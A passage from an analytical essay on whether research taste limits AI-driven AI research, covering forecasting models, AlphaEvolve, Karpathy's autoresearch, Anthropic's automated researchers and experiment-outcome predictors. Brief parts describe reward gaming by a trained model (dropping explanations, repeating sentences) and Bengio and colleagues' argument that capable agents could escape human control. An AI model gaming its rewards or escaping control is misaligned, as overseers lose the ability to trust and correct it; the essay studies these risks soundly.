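| AI 2027, at different stages | 2.77 and 1.56 | 0.64 and 0.78 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's median | 0.79 | 1.21 |

Davidson bases *r* mainly on how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older system. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses abilities the old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. They say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the top chess engines. Davidson doubles *r* to allow for this, but they think the adjustment is too small.

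They have a point about new abilities, but Davidson's approach at least starts from measured trends. The AI Futures Model had no such record for taste, and its forecasters' own estimate also fell a long way. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected an argument by Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI that *r* is probably near or below 1 once you account for the need for experiment compute and data. Eight months later Lifland's median for taste alone, excluding any help from coding, was below 1.

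### Averages and extrapolation

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, discussed the model with its authors and then questioned how it handles research taste.

One of Kwa's doubts is about averaging taste across researchers. If a lab of 1,000 replaced three people who have 3.7 times the median taste with median researchers, its average taste would fall by less than 1%. Kwa thinks the best people probably contribute much more than that, because they can set research directions for others. Lifland replied that the simplest fix would be to combine people's taste using something other than a mean, which the team had planned to do but hadn't had time for. A more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls. Lifland added that the model doesn't really account for people and AI making up for each other's weaknesses.

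Averaging taste across researchers is reasonable for experimental taste, since most researchers design their own experiments. It works less well for problem selection if a few leaders choose the problems for everyone. In that case, an AI that replaced everyone except those leaders would raise a lab's output by less than the model implies. The increase could be much larger with an AI that was excellent at choosing problems, even if it hadn't replaced anyone.

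Kwa also had no idea whether an AI 9 standard deviations above the median would have 50 times better ideas. Lifland pointed to the cap and cited the 12-person survey, whose answers imply that each standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as across the whole upper half. The ratio of the first value to the second is 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. These answers fit a lognormal curve among people, but they can't support a forecast about anything far above the best person.

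The throughput formula has a similar problem, because its parameters come from questions such as what people would do with ten times the compute, but the forecasters apply it to workforces far outside anyone's experience. Kwa suggested that superhuman researchers might learn to use less compute per experiment or coordinate better than people do, and wasn't sure this would differ from having better taste. Lifland agreed that AI should ideally have its own penalty for working in parallel.

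### Models without a separate term for taste

Coding ability and research taste might also be two ends of one spectrum, Kwa suggested, running from small tasks to large ones. If so, a model could treat them as a single skill. Kwa built one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It has one kind of labor, *L*, and a share of tasks, *f*, that AI can do:

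research output = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^*a* × *C*^*c*

People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI can do 99% of the tasks, each person's labor counts as that of a hundred people. But the exponent *a* on labor is small because research also depends on compute. If *a* is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundred times the labor multiplies output by only about 2.5. Much of the remaining growth in output comes from growth in compute.

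Even so, Kwa's median forecast is that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in 2032, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. A forecast of extremely capable AI within ten years therefore doesn't depend on treating taste as a separate multiplier, though a forecast of what happens after that might. Kwa limits the model to predicting when automation arrives, and notes that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient.

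*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out taste. This keeps the model simple and avoids guessing at a quantity nobody has measured well. But a model with only one kind of research labor can't show whether choosing experiments would hold a lab back once coding labor became abundant, because it can't vary the supply of each separately.

### How the model ties taste to general capability

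In the AI Futures Model, AI research taste depends only on effective compute. The forecasters had to decide how good that taste is when AI first automates coding, and how fast it improves after that.

The starting level for AI research taste is largely a judgment call. Kokotajlo checked it by looking at the point where AI makes coding ten times faster, which was May 2030 under Kokotajlo's settings at the time. AI taste at that point matched the median company researcher's, which sounded about right to Kokotajlo.

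To estimate how fast AI's research taste would improve, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures and assumed that taste would behave similarly. It may not, since research tasks rarely have clear right answers to train on. Yet this estimated rate is the biggest reason the new model gives a fast takeoff a lower chance than AI 2027 did.

The forecasters also set up their simulations so that runs with fast progress in coding tend to have fast progress in taste. This assumption partly explains why early automation and fast takeoff tend to occur together in their results, so that pattern isn't independent evidence that the two skills improve together.

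Updates in 2026 mostly concerned coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Kokotajlo (2026) listed three changes to the model, which were newer data on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, a faster estimate of how quickly that length is growing, and a shorter task length required for automated coding. None of these was a new measurement of taste. A later update from the AI Futures Project shortened the timelines slightly further.

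In August 2026, two months before *TasteVal* came out, Lifland told AXRP that the most important parameter for judging a fast takeoff is how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more generally capable. Lifland said essentially nobody had studied this in public, and suggested testing how well AI predicts the results of experiments or comes up with ideas.

If Sourbut is right that taste depends on recent experiments, a very capable general model could have poor taste and a much narrower system could have excellent taste. The AI Futures Model can't represent either case, because it sets every AI's taste according to its effective compute. The model assumes the link between taste and general capability, so its fast takeoffs can't be evidence that choosing experiments takes a general AI researcher.

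## The case that cheap search can replace judgment

Running enough extra experiments to make up for poor research taste now looks cheap for some kinds of AI research, though the cost varies. This challenges Premise 2, which is that a lab can't make up for poor taste this way.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The general form of this view predates current systems. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Most computer-chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and methods that used more computation and less human knowledge also won in speech recognition and computer vision.

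Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system always helps at first, but then progress levels off. A simpler method overtakes that system once enough computing is available, which takes slightly longer than a typical research project.

"The Bitter Lesson" is about what researchers should build into AI systems, but its argument extends naturally to how research is done. Sutton argues that minds and the world are too complicated to describe by hand, so a system has to find good approximations, and "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". A lab that applied this would spend less effort deciding which experiments to run and more running them.

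Games suit search better than AI research does, though. A program can play out a chess position with very little computation, and the rules determine who won, while an AI experiment can take days and still give a misleading result. Sutton also names two methods that keep improving with more computing, search and learning. Go needed both, and its programs learned from self-play how good a position was. So this history is better evidence against hand-coded judgment than against judgment in general.

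### How much volume can buy

Suppose the value of a lab's ideas follows a bell curve, and the lab tests *n* of them at random and keeps the best. The expected value of the winner, in standard deviations above the average idea, is

*n* × ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n* − 1) d*x*

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ is the share of ideas worth less than *x*. This grows very slowly, roughly like the square root of the logarithm of *n*. The last column below gives the number of tests a second team would need for an equally good winner if its ideas were one standard deviation worse on average.

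| Tests | Expected best, in standard deviations | Tests needed with worse ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | About 110 |
| 100 | 2.51 | About 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | About 50,000 |

The second team needs 11 times as many tests to match ten tests by the first team, but about 50 times as many to match a thousand. The disadvantage of having worse ideas therefore grows as the first team runs more tests.

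A bell curve may understate the value of testing many ideas, because a few ideas in AI have been worth far more than the rest. If an idea's value doubles with each standard deviation, the best of ten ideas is typically worth 2.9 times the median idea, and the best of a thousand is worth 9.4 times the median. Even then, testing a hundred times as many ideas makes the best one only about three times as valuable.

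This case against cheap search assumes that the lab keeps only one idea. Much of AI research consists of small improvements that add up. If a lab can keep every change that helps, twice as many tests give about twice the progress, at least until good ideas become scarce. A team whose tests find improvements a third as often then needs only three times as many tests to make the same progress.

### The price of a taste advantage

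The AI Futures Model falls between these cases. With unlimited coding labor, its experiment throughput grows as experiment compute to the power of 0.65, and research effort is taste times throughput. Suppose one lab's researchers all have *T* times the taste of another's. The second lab can match the first with *k* times the experiment compute, where

*k*^0.65 = *T*, so *k* = *T*^(1/0.65)

In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is rated at 3.7 times the median, which makes *k* about 7.5. So a lab of median researchers could keep up with a lab of 99.9th-percentile researchers if it had about 7.5 times the experiment compute. The exponent is a rough estimate. The lab would need about 14 times the compute with an exponent of 0.5, and about 5 times with an exponent of 0.8.

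Whether a lab can afford to replace judgment with search depends mostly on the size of the tests. At 7.5 times the compute, a $20,000 project would cost $150,000, which is probably less than a frontier lab pays a top researcher in a year. A $100 million project would cost $750 million, so hiring someone with good judgment would save money at almost any salary.

Growth in compute also helps a lab with weaker taste. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in a year, and at that pace a budget grows 7.5-fold in about 22 months. A lab that waited that long would match what a rival with better taste can do today, though the rival's compute would have grown too. The lab could instead shrink each test to about an eighth of its size and run 7.5 times as many, as long as the smaller tests are still good proxies for the full-size ones.

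All this requires cheap coding. If a lab's coding labor is fixed, even unlimited compute may not close the gap. Premise 1 therefore supports the case against premise 2, because cheap coding makes large-scale search possible as well as making selection the scarce input.

Search would need much more compute to match the superhuman taste in the forecasts. Matching an AI with 50 times the median researcher's taste would take about 400 times the compute. Search might therefore replace the best people at a lab and still do much worse than a superintelligent AI researcher.

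### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) is an evolutionary program search, which repeatedly edits the better programs in its collection and tests the results. The user marks which parts of a program may change and supplies a function that scores each version. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program, shows it to a Gemini language model along with other programs and their scores, and asks for an edit. It then runs the edited program and stores the score. Users can set up quick tests to eliminate weak candidates before longer tests start.

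AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. It searched for programs that find such methods and scored each method by how few multiplications it used. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 had stood since 1969. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

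A result from AI engineering bears more directly on premise 2. Training Gemini involves many matrix multiplications, each of which a chip has to split into blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for rules for choosing the block sizes and scored each rule by its running time on real chips. The best rule made the multiplications 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the months engineers had needed.

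One percent of a frontier training run is a lot of computing, but no test in that search used nearly as much as a training run. Premise 2, that frontier research consists of a few experiments that each need a great deal of computing, is right for ideas that only show their value in a full run. Engineers can test other parts of a frontier system separately, at full size, with very little computing.

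Google has kept using the method. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Both successes are reported by the system's developer, which does not say how many searches found nothing.

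People still chose the problems. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems that AlphaEvolve improved on, and advised on how to set them up. Novikov and colleagues divide the work so that a person defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?", which in effect automates much of experimental taste but not problem selection.

Specifying what the system should achieve can also take a lot of judgment. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and other experts working with AlphaEvolve, who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the system rewarded before it was well guided toward valid solutions. So some of the judgment saved on choosing experiments goes into writing the score that guides the search. This is still worthwhile if one score can direct thousands of experiments.

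### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, gave an AI coding agent a 630-line program for training a small language model and left it to make improvements. The agent could change almost anything in the code. Each test trained the model for five minutes and then measured its prediction error on text it had not trained on. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Together, those 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

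About one change in 35 worked, and those that did brought an average improvement of roughly half a percent. A researcher with that record would not seem to have much taste, but this hardly matters when 35 five-minute tests take less than three hours. Someone who was right three times as often would have saved about two hours of machine time per improvement.

Karpathy thinks this kind of search will work for any measure that can be evaluated reasonably efficiently, or that has a proxy that can be. He expects frontier labs to have many agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones, while people could contribute but wouldn't have to. A frontier lab's training code is far longer than 630 lines, but Karpathy calls the remaining work "just engineering".

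In Karpathy's own later use of the system, a person still helped by changing what kind of ideas the agent tried. In a Hacker News discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), Karpathy wrote that without more specific instructions the agent seems to default to something like hyperparameter tuning. For the next round, Karpathy added one sentence telling it to look for ideas in a project where people compete to train a small model quickly. The agent came back with changes to the model's design as well as its settings. Some of them worked, and training time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

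Prime Intellect, an AI company, found much the same on a larger scale when it had agents do about 10,000 runs on a version of that competition. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed people's records to keep improving.

One commenter in the same discussion pointed out that an agent running autoresearch on 16 GPUs reached the same result in an eighth of the time it took with one. Sixteen to the power of 0.75 is 8, so by this rough measure, matching a 3.7-fold taste advantage would take about 5.7 times the compute. This is a single example on a small model, but it's near the AI Futures Model's estimate.

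### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers

Both of those searches were for faster or better code. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2026) applied large-scale search to a research question, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people had preferred. Each new method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, and a new method reaches 70%, the score is 0.5.

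Two of the researchers reached 0.23 in a week. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked in parallel, for 800 hours in total, and shared their findings with one another.

The researchers chose the problem because it had a single objective score. Wen and colleagues write that "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity" if only the final result matters. They give the example of an elegant statistical method that might do worse than simply training a model on its own predictions. Wen and colleagues had expected some of the directions that worked to fail. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste.

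The comparison with people doesn't establish that, because the two researchers had far less working time and only tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Comparing the agents with and without human direction is a better test of volume. In the main experiment, a person gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, nine agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

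So agents can make a lot of progress with little guidance, and they make more when they explore different directions. This supports the idea that diversity can replace much of taste. People supplied the diversity, but this took only about one vague suggestion for every 90 hours of agent work.

The agents' methods did less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on judging answers to math problems but only 0.47 on judging code. When Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. This was the agents' most effective method according to the summary, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, well below the record. The result is poor for that method, but it is weak evidence about the overall approach because Anthropic tested only one method, once, and perhaps not the best one.

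In a later experiment, Anthropic had agents search for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in models. On deception, they made over 150 attempts in one run. Across several runs, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The researchers could not test and revise their proposals, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct contest. But premise 2 is about a similar comparison, between untested judgment and large-scale testing, and here testing did much better.

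Anthropic also reports a smaller lead over the best human proposal, which Claude's best method for deception beat by only 20%. If both comparisons use the same tests, one expert's first guess came fairly close to what the agents needed many attempts to find. Most of the agents' ideas weren't new. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique.

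This time Anthropic also searched directly on a large model instead of carrying over a method from a small one. In 60 hours, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. They closed 65% of the gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. The winning solution needed just over 2,000 training examples, so testing it took little compute even though the model was large. Post-training, like choosing the block sizes in AlphaEvolve's search, is a part of frontier research where a lab can test dozens of solutions that fail.

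### Whether a search with a language model is narrow

All three systems get their ideas from a general language model. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch still count as cheap search, because whether a system is a narrow optimizer depends on what the whole system does, wherever its ideas come from. Anthropic's agents are harder to classify because they planned their own work, although people set their problem and their score.

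The search space can be very large, however. A system that can write any code could use a stopping rule from medical trials, if its language model's training data covered them. This weakens premise 3's claim that one space leaves too much out. The claim about a single measure still holds, because none of the three systems could determine that its score was the wrong one.

The language model also supplies some judgment. Most of its suggestions were wrong, but they helped far more often than random edits would have. If each change a lab tests independently has probability *p* of helping, the lab needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one that helps. At autoresearch's rate of one in 35, that is about a hundred tests. Almost every random edit to a computer program breaks it. If only one in a million helped, the lab would need about three million tests, or nearly 30 years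 on one GPU at five minutes each.

Better language models reduce the number of tests further. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used small models and needed millions of suggestions, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands, so each test can use much more computing. At 100 hours of computing per test, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible, a thousand suggestions take 100,000 hours and a million take 100 million. The two systems differ in other ways, so the language model may not account for the whole reduction. But AlphaEvolve also did worse when Novikov and colleagues gave it only a small model or had it start from the same program every time instead of building on earlier successes, so it needed both the model's judgment and the search.

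Language models can also learn more from a failed test than an ordinary evolutionary search, which uses only the score. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that fails because the training run became unstable. An evolutionary search might drop the whole direction, whereas a language model can read the logs, change a setting and try again. They base this on trial runs during development, not on a controlled comparison.

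Search without a language model works best when the search space is small or each test takes very little compute. Sixty random combinations of settings have about a 95% chance of including one from the best 5%, however many settings there are, and that is often good enough for tuning. Neural architecture search automates the design of the network itself. People typically list the building blocks and the ways to connect them, and the program tries combinations, often through random variation or evolution. When critics said autoresearch had reinvented this, Karpathy replied that the older method was "totally useless by comparison", because it could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments in the same way. He was defending his own project, but autoresearch can try changes that the older method cannot.

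Matrix multiplication allows a fairer comparison, since people had already worked on it using specialized search programs with no language model. AlphaEvolve beat the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix, by one to three multiplications each, but only tied them for 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices. So narrow search had already found most of what there was to find where a computer can check every answer exactly and quickly. The program that AlphaEvolve wrote to find its 48-multiplication method is also a narrow optimizer, which adjusts numbers to reduce an error and contains no language model.

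## The case that a narrow predictor can choose experiments

A lab can make up for poor judgment by running hundreds of experiments if each one takes five minutes. If each takes days, the lab would rather predict the results and run only the most promising experiments. Premise 3 is that good choices can't come from a system that searches one space and optimizes one measure. The main argument against it is that choosing an experiment is a prediction problem. A system that predicts results well can rank the options, and ranking them doesn't require agency or a researcher's full range of skills.

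### Choosing by formula

Suppose a team's best training recipe so far scores 70 on some test, and the team uses a predictor to forecast the scores of two experiments. Experiment A makes a small change to that recipe and has a predicted score of 71, with a standard deviation of 1. Experiment B tests a new method and has a predicted score of 69, with a standard deviation of 5.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which an experiment should raise the best score. A result below 70 counts as zero, because the team would simply keep its old recipe. If the prediction is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the best score so far is *b*, then

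expected improvement = (*μ* − *b*) × Φ(*z*) + *σ* × φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *b*) ÷ *σ*

As before, Φ is the share of the bell curve below a point and φ is its height there.

| Experiment | Chance of beating 70 | Expected improvement | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 1.08 points | 0.50 bits |
| B | 42% | 1.53 points | 2.35 bits |

By this rule, the team should run B even though it will probably do worse than the current recipe. B has a fair chance of a large gain, and if it fails, the team loses only the resources used for the test.

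Bayesian optimization applies a rule like this repeatedly. A statistical model predicts the result of every untested option and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the rule picks one option. After somebody runs that experiment, the model updates its predictions and the rule picks again.

Expected information gain, in the last column, is how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about some question:

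expected information gain = *H*(before) − average *H*(after)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and one whose answer is 99% certain has about 0.08. The average covers every possible result of the experiment, weighted by its predicted probability. In the table, the question is how good each recipe really is, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point.

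The two rules can lead to different choices. If the predictor predicted a score of 60 for B, with the same uncertainty as before, B's expected improvement would fall to 0.04 points while its information gain would stay at 2.35 bits. A team that only wanted a higher score should then run A.

Both rules need only predictions and arithmetic. Predictions with error bars also help detect anomalies, which a narrow system would miss according to premise 3. If the error on Basque is predicted to fall by 1%, with a standard deviation of 1%, and it falls by 50%, the result is 49 standard deviations from the prediction. A simple script could flag that, although somebody would still have to discover that the training data included test pages.

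However, somebody has to supply the list of options and either the score or the question. Expected improvement also measures only the gain from the next experiment, so it leaves out the value of a test that scores badly but leads to a better line of work.

### Fifty chemists and an optimizer

In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) built an optimizer that uses such a rule, expected improvement, and compared it with 50 chemists and engineers on the same task. The task was to find the conditions that give the highest yield for a key reaction in making a Bristol-Myers Squibb drug compound. The team ran 1,728 combinations of conditions in the laboratory and turned the results into an online game in which each player could try up to 20 batches of five.

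The players did better in the first batch, when the optimizer was still choosing at random. After the fifth batch, the optimizer was ahead on average. All of its runs found the best yield, typically within 50 experiments, while 28 of the 50 players came within 1% of that yield. Shields and colleagues concluded that the optimizer was more efficient and more consistent than people.

Many players stopped early because they thought they had finished. The optimizer's lead would no longer be statistically significant if each of them would have found perfect conditions in the next batch, but that assumption is far too generous to the players. Knowing when to stop is also part of experimental taste.

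The three best sets of conditions all used an unconventional ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal in the catalyst. Shields and colleagues suggest that experts may favor ligands they know from related reactions, a preference the optimizer did not start with.

People had made many of the choices before the game began, though. They picked the reaction, what to measure and the five conditions to vary. They then used chemical intuition, earlier studies and a clustering program to cut the possible combinations from a conservatively estimated one million or so to 1,728. The optimizer could find the unconventional ligand only because the remaining combinations included it.

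Shields and colleagues also tried to predict yields for two ligands that were not on the list. Their best model did well on one, but every model did poorly on the other. The best conditions for that second ligand still ranked near the top. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a narrow system can beat experts inside a space experts defined, and it gives some support to the concern in premise 3 about options outside that space.

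### Forecasting which idea will win

Ideas in AI research are harder to list than solvents and temperatures because they come as descriptions and code, so newer predictors use language models. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict which of two ideas would perform better on more benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, using 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the base model. The system could also search older papers.

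It got 77% of the test pairs right, where a pair counted only if it chose the better idea in both orders. GPT-4.1 with the same paper search but without the extra training got about 52%, and newer reasoning models did little better.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and gave them 45 of the harder pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. If you pick the best researcher on each topic after seeing the answers, the human score rises to 27. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority is impressive on a task this hard for experts, but it leads the best individuals by only two pairs.

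The most realistic test used unpublished ideas. Researchers in an earlier study had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases, or 64%. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

A predictor like this might rely on shortcuts, such as preferring the longer description. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the predictor got 81% of pairs right when the shortcut favored the correct answer and 69% when it favored the wrong one. Shortcuts may therefore explain part of the predictor's accuracy, but probably not most of it.

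*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model. Its dataset has 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, got 20% of the test pairs right before training on the task and 77% after. Random guessing would get 25%, because the model again had to pick the better idea in both orders of the pair. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting but without that training, got 61%.

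So on this task, specialized training helped more than the much greater general ability of a leading 2025 model. The advantage didn't transfer well to other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the best small models scored 46% to 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%.

Most of the trained models also favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs. This preference helps on a leaderboard, where later methods are often better, but it can't help a lab choose between two ideas it had this week. One version justified some choices by calling an idea more recent when the description had no dates.

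### Learning from a lab's own experiments

A lab also has records of its own experiments, including failed ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* used 2,653 such records from nine research setups, which ranged from training small language models from scratch to making an existing model run faster. The experiments took about 172,000 GPU-hours in total. In this paper, a research world model predicts how much a proposed change will help before anyone tests it. Its input is the change, a description of the setup and the records of earlier experiments.

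The main predictor was Claude Opus 5, which read the records in its prompt and had no extra training. The comparison included two simple statistical methods. Nearest neighbors finds the most similar past experiments and predicts their median result, while ridge regression predicts the result from a weighted sum of the change's features. The table shows how well each method ranked experiments it had not seen, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The two columns cover different sets of five setups, so scores can only be compared within a column.

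| Predictor | Records from the same setup | Records from other setups only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The first column supports narrow prediction. With records from the same setup, ridge regression ranked experiments better than one of the strongest general models did without records. Having records also mattered more than the choice of language model. In one setup, the weakest of 13 language models with records beat the strongest without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its ranking score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest setting brought the score to 0.89.

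The simple methods do much worse in the second column. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, so nearest neighbors predicted a gain. But the recipe in this setup already used Muon, and the variant made the results worse. Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse they would be without any records, presumably because it could combine the recipe with what it knew about Muon.

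A longer test simulated eight rounds of research on a small language model. Each round brought 16 new candidates, and the predictor picked three to run. When Opus 5 started with 244 records from the same setup, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger than when it started with none, on average over five simulations. Records from other setups made it 11.6% larger. Opus 5 made the predictions in every case, so these figures measure the value of the records.

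A rough calculation shows how many experiments a good ranking can replace. If predicted and actual values follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, the top-ranked candidate is on average *r* times as far above the mean as the true best one. The best of 16 candidates averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so with a correlation of 0.8 the top-ranked one averages about 1.4. A lab choosing at random would have to run about eight experiments to find one that good. With a correlation of 0.5, it would have to run about three to match the top-ranked candidate. Having Opus 5 score 16 candidates cost about $6, roughly 5% of the cost of running one typical experiment in the collection.

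### Whether pilots need an agent

Foster and colleagues tested how well a model could predict the best candidate with and without running pilot experiments. Their research program averaged 0.684 when it picked one of 15 candidates at random, and 0.748 when it could run all 15 before picking. With a model that only read the candidates and past results, the program reached 0.711, about 42% of the gain from running all 15. With a model that could first run five-minute pilot experiments, it reached 0.729, or about 70% of the gain.

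With reading alone, the program also saved a lot of computing, matching the random picker's 24-hour score in just under 15 hours. So a predictor with no agency was already useful. A little agency seems to have helped further, but the difference between the two versions is uncertain because each beat random selection in about 59% of comparisons between individual runs.

Separate tests on past experiments show a clearer benefit from pilots. Three leading models that only read the candidates picked the better of two about 65% to 67% of the time, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69%. Accuracy was 79% with five-minute pilots and 84% with four-hour pilots. Much of a pilot could probably be a fixed script that trains on less data for less time. But designing a good pilot takes some experimental taste, because the details affect how well it predicts. Pilots that removed the learning-rate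 schedule, for example, were much less accurate.

### Predicting which papers will matter

In all these tests, people had already chosen the benchmark, so none covers problem selection. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, came closer by training models to predict which of two papers would get more citations. They built 720,341 pairs from papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, matching the two papers in each pair by field and date. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70% to 83%, slightly above the 82% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. In computer science, however, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and the trained model 83.5%.

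The model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in physics, from 64% to 71%. Some of what attracts citations evidently carries over between fields, though Sourbut expects that most taste does not.

Citations are a poor measure of whether a question was worth asking, because they also reflect how popular the topic is. The model also read the titles and abstracts of finished papers, and abstracts often report results that a lab choosing its next project would not yet have. Tong and colleagues' work therefore suggests that a specialized model can learn what a research community values, which is only part of problem selection.

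### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want to avoid agency for a different reason. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they argue that very capable agents could pursue goals nobody intended and escape human control. They propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, with one part that would generate theories to explain the available data and another that would answer questions with probabilities based on those theories. Developers would train it to explain what it observes and never to achieve a goal in the world.

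Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities like these can be turned into experimental designs without an agent. One way is to calculate each experiment's expected information gain. Suppose a spam filter improved the small model in the nine-language task, and there are two equally likely explanations. Either the spam was harmful, or most of it was in English and removing it made room for more Zulu. Repeating the run would give the same result under both explanations, so it would provide no information about which is right. A run that removes the spam but keeps each language's share fixed should still show the gain under the first explanation but not the second, so it could provide nearly a full bit. The system only has to supply the probabilities. A formula can rank the experiments, and a person can decide whether to run the top one.

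Gwern's proof still applies, because an agent with the same knowledge would do at least as well. But Bengio and colleagues claim only that their system could provide many of the benefits of AI without the extreme risks, so they don't need it to match the best agent.

Scientist AI would not be narrow, though. To propose the theory about Zulu, it would have to know about languages, web pages and how models learn. The proposal therefore challenges premise 3's claim about agency but not its claim about breadth. It is also a research plan, so the evidence that prediction works without agency has to come from simpler systems, such as Foster and colleagues' ranking model.

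### Where the proposals come from

A ranking model can't choose an experiment that nobody has proposed. Even when Foster and colleagues let their program pick whichever of the 15 candidates had the best true test score, it averaged only 0.759, where 1 is the best published result. Reaching 1 would take better candidates, more running time or better predictions about which candidates to build on.

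One reply is that language models can write as many proposals as a lab wants. Foster and colleagues found that their ranking model's advantage over a random pick grew with the number of candidates. Another reply is that a good predictor can be used to train a better proposer. Tong and colleagues used their citation predictor to train a second model to suggest follow-up research. Three other language models chose its ideas over the untrained version's about 80% of the time, but nobody carried out the ideas.

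Training against a predictor is risky because the proposer may learn to produce ideas that the predictor overrates. Mule and colleagues had a version of this problem when they rewarded a model for correct forecasts accompanied by written explanations. The model stopped writing explanations, and when they penalized short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. A lab that trained its proposer this way would need to keep running real experiments to check the predictor.

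The need for proposals does show that a predictor is not a complete researcher, but a separate system could supply them.

### How narrow these predictors really are

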